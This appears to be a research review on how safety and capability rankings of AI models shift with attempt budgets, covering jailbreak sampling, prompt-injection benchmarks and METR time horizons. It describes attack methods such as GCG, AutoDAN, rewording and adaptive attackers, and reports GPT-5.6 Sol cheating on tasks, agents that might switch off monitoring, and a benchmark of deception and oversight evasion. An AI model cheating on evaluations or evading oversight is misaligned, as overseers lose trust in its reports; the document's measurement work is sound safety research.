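The two models in the opening section differ in this way. Model A gives a harmful answer half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. Model B gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries on every prompt.

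| Tries at each prompt | Prompts on which A has failed | Prompts on which B has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 2.00% | 1.98% |
| 21 | 2.00% | 2.08% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 63.2% |

B looks safer at one try, but at 1,000 tries it has failed on over thirty times as many prompts as A. In general, if one model fails often on a small share c of prompts and another fails on every prompt at a low rate ε, their ranking flips at about c/ε tries. Here c is 0.02 and ε is 0.001, so it flips at about 20 tries.

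### More tries and more users

Suppose instead that a million people each send one prompt, picked at random from the same set. A gives about 10,000 harmful answers and B about 1,000, and the ratio stays at ten to one however many users there are. The chance of at least one harmful answer among n such users is 1 − (1 − m)^n, where m is the model's average failure rate, so the model with the lower average is safer at every n. How failures are spread across prompts affects the ranking only when people retry the same prompt.

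A provider that wants few people to receive something harmful should therefore compare averages. A provider worried about what one determined person can extract should compare the share of requests that still produce nothing harmful after many tries. Neither measure accounts for users sharing prompts that work. Once somebody finds a prompt that A answers harmfully half the time, anyone can copy it and expect success within a few tries, whereas a copied prompt that worked on B has a one in a thousand chance of working again on each try.

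Even a tiny average chance of a harmful output adds up over many queries. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful output, produces one such output a day on average.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

In the paper's experiment with 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied when each gave one answer per request, but after 10,000 answers per request they were ten points apart, with Llama the less safe of the two. According to the paper, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, and this reversed after about 1,000 answers per request. The paper's sentence on the reversal names "Llama-3.2-8B", which must be a slip, since the study includes no such model. Someone choosing between the two would pick Llama if they expected attackers to give up after a hundred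 tries, but Qwen if they expected ten thousand.

The single-answer test was also a poor basis for ranking the other models. The 1.6% rate that Llama and Qwen share is five requests out of 313. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave harmful answers to three requests, and Olmo-3-7B to one. After 10,000 answers per request, the rates were 27.1% for Phi-4 and 17.9% for Olmo. Phi-4 still had the higher rate, but the initial difference of two requests was weak evidence for that order.

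Counts over thousands of answers are vulnerable to the judge's errors. The judge was a language model that scored each answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.75 or more as harmful. They acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly marked one refusal in 10,000 as harmful, at random, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 10,000 answers to each.

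*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that different judging procedures produced sharply different success rates from the same results, and that a procedure that looks only for the absence of a refusal can give high scores to incoherent text. Checking by hand, the researchers found at least one real success in 100 plain attempts for about 42% of 50 harmful goals. They warn that this figure does not establish the chance of failure per answer. It would fit both a model that always complies with 42% of the goals and one that complies with every goal about once in 180 tries.

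Two models can also swap safety rankings within far fewer tries. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports success rates for five attack methods with 1 and with 50 sampled answers. The table compares Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack method | Gemma, 1 answer | Llama, 1 answer | Gemma, 50 answers | Llama, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
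| GCG | 25% | 32% | 73% | 65% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 37% | 37% | 84% | 68% |
| AutoDAN | 61% | 71% | 96% | 96% |
| BEAST | 9% | 21% | 27% | 52% |
| PAIR | 18% | 12% | 44% | 36% |

Only GCG gives a full reversal, with Gemma safer at one answer and Llama safer at 50. The two models tie at one answer but not at 50 under REINFORCE-GCG, while under AutoDAN they tie only at 50. Gemma is safer throughout under BEAST, and Llama is safer throughout under PAIR, so the choice of attack matters at least as much here as the number of answers. A third model in the study, a version of Llama 3 with added protection, had the lowest rate in every column.

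Rankings seem less likely to reverse once the number of attempts is already large. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that much of the rise in success comes between small and moderate numbers of samples, and that further samples add less. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compares defenses for Llama2-7B at six budgets from 1,200 to 7,200 attempts. Between the smallest and largest budgets, the failure rate rises from 91.4% to 98.0% for the undefended model, from 40.7% to 58.0% for one existing defense, and from 17.3% to 22.0% for another. The paper's own defense has the lowest rate at every budget, with 14.0% at the largest.

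### Estimating a failure too rare to see

Drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests produces more than three million answers per model, but still can't measure a failure that happens once in a million. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference between the two versions.

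1. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing it makes the model more compliant.
2. They tune how strongly to do this, how much of the original model to mix back in, and after how many tokens to return to the original. They use a tenth of the requests for this step and aim for the least random error in the final estimate.
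3. They draw answers from the unsafe version. For each harmful answer x, they divide p(x), the probability that the original model gives exactly that answer, by q(x), the probability that the unsafe version does.
4. They add up these ratios and divide by the total number of answers, harmless ones included.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version once in ten, with each harmful answer 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful. Weighting each by 1/1,000 gives a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000. A tester who drew 500 answers from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

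In this idealized case, ordinary sampling would need about a thousand times as many answers for the same precision. The measured saving was 10- to 20-fold. The ratios vary widely among real harmful answers, and a few large ones can dominate the average. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't apply it to closed models. The researchers tried it only on single questions to models that answer without a separate reasoning stage.

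More efficient estimates made it possible to study how wording affects the chance of a harmful answer. Grok-3, a model from xAI, rephrased 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to the original wording was 1 in 8 million for Llama-3.1-8B and 1 in 1.1 million for Phi-4. With the most harmful rewording for each model, the chance was 28% for Llama and 19% for Phi-4, so their ranking flips if an attacker can try 25 wordings. On another request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest estimate of the three models for the original wording, at zero, and by far the highest for the worst rewording, at 14%.

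These two examples can't show how common such flips are, especially since estimates as low as one in millions are shaky. They do show that the number of attempts means little unless the tester also states what the attacker may vary. Someone repeating the original wording to Phi-4 would need about a million tries on average to succeed once, compared with five using the best rewording.

### Forecasting large budgets from small tests

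Testers can also extrapolate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the fact that requests differ in how easily they break. They assume that the chance of success per try varies over requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that tries at the same request are independent. The share of requests still unbroken after many tries is then approximately

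C·N^(−α)

where N is the number of tries, and C and α come from fitting the distribution. A small α means that many requests have a chance very close to zero, so the curve rises slowly. If half of the requests are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, ten times as many tries leave 40% of that half, so the forecast for 1,000 tries is that 80% of requests have broken.

Under this formula, the system with the larger α eventually fails on more requests, even if it was much safer on a single attempt. But a beta distribution gives every request some chance of breaking, so every system's failure rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. The distribution would therefore not fit Model A, which never fails on 98% of prompts.

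Feng and colleagues tested the forecast on 159 harmful requests with three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate straight into the pass@k formula was off by 12.04 points. That method predicts zero chance of success for any request with no successes in 100 tries, but many such requests succeed before the thousandth try.

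In the same study, two attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini also switched rank as the number of tries grew. ADV-LLM worked more often at one try, but random changes to the text of the request had overtaken it by 15 tries. At 1,000 tries, the random changes succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%. A tester who chose the attack that looked strongest at one try would underestimate the risk from attackers who try many times.

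At 1,000 tries with random changes, which model looks safer depends on the judge. The rates for GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B were 92.6% and 97.6% under one judge, and 88.6% and 88.0% under the other. The gap under the second judge is only about one request.

Forecasting what happens when many users send many different queries is a separate problem, because the worst query may not appear in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues studied this problem at Anthropic in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows a particular behavior, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A query that the model refuses in every test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

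Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of floods and other record events, suggests that for large n the logarithm of Q(n) shrinks toward zero as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm by the same factor. For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8 and the worst one in 1,000 at least 10^−6. The exponent went from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives 10^−4.5 for the worst query in 10,000, and applying it once more gives about 10^−3.4, or 1 in 2,400, for the worst in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

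For misuse, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error, because they make a model look safer to release than it is. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

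To save compute, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The same paper used forecasts to choose between two models for red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku each wrote attack queries, with Sonnet assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. In one example, Sonnet's most effective query beat Haiku's when both wrote the same number of queries, and the gap widened as that number grew. But at equal cost, Haiku could write ten times as many queries and found a more effective attack, as the forecast had predicted. So a ranking of red-teaming models can reverse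 when the budget limits money instead of the number of queries.

Across 223 combinations of test size, budget and price, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time. Always picking the more frequent winner would have been right 54% of the time. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. Predicting a ranking requires forecast errors smaller than the gap between the two systems, and here they often weren't. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries in deployment resemble those in the test, and they note that real adversaries may adapt.

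### Prompt injection at 1 and at 15 attempts

The main repeated threat to an agent that reads web pages and emails is prompt injection. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which describes the tests done before release, reports results on a benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan and others. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, taken from a public competition and selected because they worked on several models. It measures the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The card's text gives the rates at both 1 and 15 attempts for three models.

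| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The models' ranking does not change. The two Claude models' rates grow by almost the same factor, 10 and 11, so the ratio between them hardly changes. Sol's rate grows more slowly, by a factor of 6.5, but one attempt on Sol already succeeds more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5.

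Models with close scores are the most likely to change places. At 15 attempts, Opus 4.8 is just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 (5.9%), and Sol is just ahead of GPT-5.5 (20.8%). Either order could reverse at another number of attempts or in a repeat of the same test. Comparisons between companies are also complicated because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include some.

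Other tests in the card use an attacker that improves by practicing on the scenarios. For these, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Which system looks safer sometimes depends on the measure used. This also happens in the earlier system card for Sonnet 5, which includes the older Sonnet 4.6. All four models in the table write out their reasoning before acting.

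| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with an extra filter on incoming text | Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Coding, with an extra filter on incoming text | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, no extra safeguards | Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 6 of 14 |
| Computer use, no extra safeguards | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |

Each scenario allowed 200 attempts, so these comparisons are between one attempt and 200. Both reversals rest on a single scenario, which makes them weak evidence about the models. A browser test with 10 attempts in each of 129 environments shows the underlying difference more clearly. Attempts succeeded four times as often against Opus 5 (3.70%) as against Sonnet 5 (0.93%), but the number of environments with at least one success was almost the same, at 11 and 9. Within those environments, an average of more than four in ten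 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with just over one in ten against Sonnet 5. Opus 5 therefore resembles Model A more than Sonnet 5 does, although Sonnet 5 did better on both the share of successful attempts and the number of environments affected.

### When attempts are not independent

If every attempt on every scenario had the same independent chance of success, the success rate at one attempt would determine the rate at any number of attempts. The table compares that prediction with measured rates for five models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 figures, which come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports the Opus 4.6 figures, which come from a test of computer use without safeguards.

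| Model | 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 100.0% | 78.6% |

The prediction is always too high, and the error grows with the number of attempts. For Opus 4.5, it is close at 10 attempts but 36 percentage points too high at 100. Someone who applied the formula to the one-attempt rate would conclude that a persistent attacker always succeeds, but in more than a third of these cases every attempt failed.

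One possible reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others, even if the attempts on each one are independent. Another is that the attempts may resemble each other, so an attack that follows a failed one tends to fail too. Both would lower the curve, and we can't tell them apart from the totals in the table. The scenario counts show that successes were spread very unevenly. In the coding test without extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. Spread evenly, those successes would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but they broke 13. In the computer-use test, every success against Opus 5 came from a single scenario out of 14.

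An attacker who learns from failures raises the curve. Suppose three attackers each have a 1% chance of success on the first attempt. The first repeats an attack whose outcome never varies, so its chance of success is still 1% after ten attempts. The second makes ten independent attempts and reaches 9.6%. The third learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point to the next attempt's chance, and reaches 43.5%. Differences in difficulty can never raise a curve above the prediction for independent attempts. A measured curve above that prediction would therefore be evidence that the attacker was learning, or at least avoiding attacks similar to those that had failed.

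Adaptation can also change which model looks safer. On the fixed list of attacks, Opus 4.8 was only slightly safer than Sonnet 5 at 15 attempts. In the adaptive tests, with both models reasoning before they acted and without extra safeguards, Sonnet 5 was much safer each time. The attack success rates per attempt were 7.03% for Opus 4.8 and 0.31% for Sonnet 5 in coding, 7.14% and 2.25% in computer use, and 31.5% and 0.93% in the browser. The scenarios differ between the tests, so adaptation may not explain all of this change. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, similarly note that the success of such attacks depends on the threat model, the number of attempts, the judge and the defense.

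Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive. The attacker practices on the same scenarios used in the test and gets up to 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually can't see the system they are attacking, and each further attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. A service that reliably blocks an account after a few failed attacks keeps each attacker near the low-attempt end of the curve, unless the attacker can open new accounts.

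## Agents ranked at 50% and at 80% reliability

An attacker can usually resend a failed request with little effort, but someone who gives an agent a day's work may not be able to repeat it. They need to know how often the agent succeeds at tasks of that length. METR's time horizons are meant to measure this, and the ranking of two agents can reverse when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

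### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. METR gets from these tasks to a horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it relies on estimates.
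2. Each agent attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, which predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The horizon at reliability p is the task length at which the curve passes through p.

For a task of length t, the curve is

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and the slope β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to p and solving for t gives

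horizon at p = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The time horizon is h at p = 0.5 and h·(1/4)^(1/β) at p = 0.8, which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and a sixteenth of h if β is 0.5. METR runs no separate test for 80%. A METR researcher explained in a reply to Moss (2026), *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, that the 80% figure is another point on the same curve and was at first an afterthought.

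A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, so an agent can succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Two reversals in the published figures

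The first reversal appeared in December 2025, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its results. Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but a slightly shorter 80% horizon. The reversal disappeared in January 2026, when METR enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

| Task set | Reliability | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
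|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 4 h 49 min | 2 h 53 min |
| Original | 80% | 27 min | 32 min |
| Enlarged | 50% | 5 h 20 min | 3 h 57 min |
| Enlarged | 80% | 42 min | 41 min |

Neither the one-minute lead nor the five-minute gap on the original set is meaningful by itself. shash42 (2025) pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the original set had only 14 tasks taking between one and four hours. Most of the gap between these agents' 80% and 50% horizons lies in that range, so a few tasks strongly influenced both slopes.

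METR's data still contains a second reversal. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the figures in METR's data file as of October 2026. The Opus 4.5 figures differ from those above because METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% interval for the 50% horizon | 95% interval for the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 8.5–55.1 h | 1.6–6.7 h |
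| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 5.3–60.6 h | 27–170 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 90 min | 3.9–11.6 h | 52–159 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 3.3–13.6 h | 32–132 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 3.1–12.8 h | 24–109 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 2.7–10.4 h | 21–105 min |

Among the 15 pairs of these six agents, only Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro switch order between 50% and 80% reliability. Their slopes can be calculated from the two published horizons, using β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon). Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 10.3 times its 80% horizon, which gives a slope of 0.59. For Gemini, the ratio is 4.3 and the slope is 0.96.

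The two curves cross at the task length t where β₁·ln(h₁/t) = β₂·ln(h₂/t), which means

ln t = (β₂·ln h₂ − β₁·ln h₁)/(β₂ − β₁)

With h₁ = 720 minutes for Opus and h₂ = 384 minutes for Gemini, the two curves cross at a length t of about 2 hours 16 minutes, where both predict 73% success. Opus has the longer horizon at reliability levels below 73%, and Gemini has the longer horizon above that.

| Required reliability | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
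|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 h | 6 h 24 min |
| 70% | 2 h 53 min | 2 h 38 min |
| 80% | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 30 min |
| 90% | 18 min | 39 min |
| 95% | 5 min | 18 min |

Opus has about twice Gemini's time horizon at 50% reliability, but only about half of it at 90%. Their predicted success rates on tasks of the same length are much closer. On an eight-hour task, the curves predict 56% success for Opus and 45% for Gemini. On a half-hour task, they predict 87% for Opus and 92% for Gemini. Where a curve is fairly flat, a difference of a few points in success rate corresponds to a large difference in task length.

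### How failures on easy tasks lower the 80% horizon

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) gives several reasons to distrust small differences at 80% reliability, mainly that the fitted curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks.

The fitted h and β are the values that make the agent's actual results most probable. An outcome with probability q under the curve adds −ln q to the total penalty. If the predicted chance of failing a ten-second task is 0.1%, one failure adds 6.9, but if it is 5%, the same failure adds only 3.0. A steep curve may describe the long tasks well but incur a large penalty for a few failures on trivial ones, so the fitted curve is flatter. This tends to lengthen the 50% horizon and shorten the 80% horizon.

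METR showed the effect by altering Opus 4.6's results to count every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, which is longer than Gemini's 90 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The test shows that results on tasks of a few minutes strongly affect a figure that people use to judge hour-long work. It doesn't show that Opus is really ahead at 80%, because Gemini might gain from the same alteration.

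An agent that occasionally fails a trivial task is unreliable, but a logistic curve describes this kind of unreliability badly because it assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. METR also tried a curve with a ceiling of 99.5%. Under that ceiling, the agent can't reach 99.9% reliability on any task, however short, and the curve's slope no longer has to account for the failures on trivial tasks.

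Under the alternative curves that METR considers reasonable, recent agents' 50% horizons fall by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rise by up to 100%. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would need to rise by only 29% to match Gemini's published figure. The alternative curves would probably change Gemini's figure too, but METR found that other agents' horizons generally changed less than those of Opus 4.6, which is closest to the limit of what the task set can measure.

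Errors in task lengths bias 80% horizons downward, because a long task listed as short affects the fit more than a short task listed as long. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. METR estimates that 80% of the lengths that people guessed rather than measured are within a factor of four of the true value. Its rough correction for these errors would raise 80% horizons by about 20%, but METR can't rule out any increase from zero to 50%.

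Opus 4.6's lead at 50% is uncertain too. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts its 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, not far above Gemini's 6.4 hours on the full set. Most agents' 50% horizons change by only 5% to 10% when these tasks are left out. Opus 4.6's drop comes mainly from RE-Bench, five research engineering tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

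### One slope for every agent

If all agents have the same β, the ratio of two agents' horizons is h₁/h₂ at every reliability, so their order never changes. Likewise, the order of the binormal filters could change only if their b's differed.

To compare the two assumptions, METR left out a family of similar tasks, fitted the curves to the remaining results and predicted how each agent would do on the omitted family. Predictions were more accurate with a single slope for all agents than with separate slopes or any other curve METR tried. With the single slope, Opus 4.6's horizons become roughly 8 hours 20 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 35 minutes at 80%.

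Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, independently reached the same result with 26 AI systems and the same 228 tasks. They scored the predictions in twelve ways, and the common slope did better on eleven, including all three that test the 80% horizon directly. Those three scores penalize failures on tasks shorter than the estimated horizon and successes on longer ones. They provide the most direct evidence against the published reversals, because the two agents change places when ranked by their 80% horizons.

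Nguyen and Fithian then built two models that predicted even better. Both drop the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time and keep one slope for all agents. Each agent therefore has a single ability score, and the ranking is the same at every reliability level.

They also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so a tiny gain in ability can move a horizon in that range by many minutes. The two horizons in the first reversal, 27 and 32 minutes, are near the upper end of the range, so the gap between them probably reflects an even smaller difference in ability than it seems to.

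These tests don't prove that all agents have the same slope. With 228 tasks, estimating a slope for each agent adds more noise than information, and a larger set could reveal real differences. For now, the best guess about which agent is better at 80% comes mostly from the 50% ranking.

The size of the 80% horizons is also disputed. Moss reanalyzed the data with a model that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and argued that METR's 80% figures are off by about a factor of ten. Nguyen and Fithian's second model also allows for such differences, but for the strongest systems it predicts almost the same success rates as the simple curve with a common slope. This makes an error that large in the average success rates unlikely.

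### Wide intervals, and no figure for 99%

METR computes its intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. At 80%, Gemini's interval of 52 to 159 minutes lies inside Opus 4.6's interval of 27 to 170 minutes. At 50%, the two intervals overlap between 5.3 and 11.6 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that it is "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels" in this range.

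Two agents' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the agents is real, because agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. In January 2026, METR wrote that the uncertainty in comparing two agents is a bit smaller than their separate intervals suggest, but that it still makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. Showing that a ranking reverses would require an interval for the difference between the two agents at each reliability level, much as Yang required for pass@k.

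The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including it widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if the error multiplied every task's time by the same factor, it would multiply every agent's horizon by that factor too, and the ranking would not change.

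All these problems get worse at 99% reliability, and METR publishes no horizons for that level. Extending the two curves that far gives horizons of 19 seconds for Opus 4.6 and about three minutes for Gemini. A ranking based on these figures would depend on the short tasks, where the logistic curve fits badly.

### Which reliability suits which safety question

Someone misusing an agent can succeed even if it is unreliable, provided they can retry and can tell whether an attempt worked. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent makes an attack feasible should therefore look at low success rates. At a 30% success rate, the curves give time horizons of about 50 hours for Opus 4.6 and 15.5 hours for Gemini, although 50 hours is far longer than METR's longest task.

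Retries help less in practice because attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. In the GPT-5 example, even unlimited retries would raise the share of tasks solved only from about half to about two thirds. A user who needs every attempt to succeed, as pass^k requires, could count on only about a third of the tasks.

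An agent that may take irreversible actions, such as deleting records or sending payments, needs reliability well above 80%, because at 80% per task it completes five independent tasks in a row only 33% of the time. If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the flatter curve gives a persistent misuser a better chance on long tasks and an operator less dependable work on short ones.

Even a 99% horizon would not show that an agent can be trusted with such actions. METR gives the same score to an agent that stops and reports a problem as to one that deletes the wrong database, since both have failed the task. The operator needs to know the rate of harmful failures, and ranking two agents by that rate could give a different order than ranking them by all failures. The horizons also come mainly from software work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the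 agent has to use a computer by looking at the screen.

An agent that pursues its own aims, for example by trying to switch off its monitoring, may also be unable to retry, because one failed attempt could alert the operators. An evaluator studying this risk should therefore care more about high reliability than one studying misuse of the same agent.

### Newer agents and harder tests

The six agents in the table were all released by April 2026, and newer ones have been harder to measure. METR could not measure a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. According to Metavert, its 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The first figure puts Sol just behind Opus 4.6, and the other two put it far ahead of every agent in the table. METR's report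 gave no 80% horizon for Sol, so its ranks at 50% and 80% can't be compared.

Cheating also affects comparisons between older agents. In a review covering February and March 2026, METR judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. If one agent cheats more than another on long tasks, its curve looks flatter than it should, which could create or hide a reversal.

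In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which results to pursue. A very long time horizon on tasks that a program can grade may therefore be weak evidence of reliability on work that requires judgment.

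METR published its most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

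Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also used a demanding standard, testing six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capabilities, so that standard can't rank them. To find out whether their order changes with the reliability required, a tester would need to report how often each model succeeds at several levels of difficulty, including some that the models can pass.

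## How often rankings reverse and how much data it takes to know

The reversed time horizons may come only from noise in METR's fitted slopes, and Yang's confidence bands supported few of the published pass@k crossings. To judge how common real reversals are, we also need the studies that looked for a change in order and found little or none.

### Studies in which the order held

In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open models 1,052 invented scenarios in which a model might deceive people, cheat on a test or evade oversight. Another language model checked each response against a list of warning signs written for that scenario. A response's score is the weighted share of those signs found in it, and the scenario counts against the tested model if the score exceeds a cut-off, normally 0.3.

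When the researchers moved the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5, they found only minor swaps in the middle of the ranking. The rank correlation between any two cut-offs was above 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. Their figures also show a swap at the bottom that they overlooked. The worst model was glm-4.7 at 0.1 and 0.5, but Qwen3-235B at 0.3. The gap was only about two percentage points each time.

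The figures for the other cut-offs don't fit the paper's main results. In those figures, glm-5 scores above 0.1 in 48.2% of scenarios, but in the main table the judge finds a warning sign in only 25.8%. The main table allows a safer check, because finding at least one sign is the same as using a cut-off of zero. Four of the 55 pairs of models change order between cut-offs of zero and 0.3, and in all four the models are within about four points of each other at 0.3.

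Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, compared eight models that read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. On a dataset with 71 diagnostic labels, they set a threshold for each label at which the model caught 80% of the positive cases. They then averaged the specificity, the share of negative cases correctly cleared, across the labels. Average specificity ranked the models in exactly the same order as AUC.

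The order by F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, was somewhat different. The difference must come from averaging over 71 labels, because for a single label at a fixed recall, fewer false alarms always mean a higher F1. A few extra false alarms lower F1 much more for a rare condition than for a common one.

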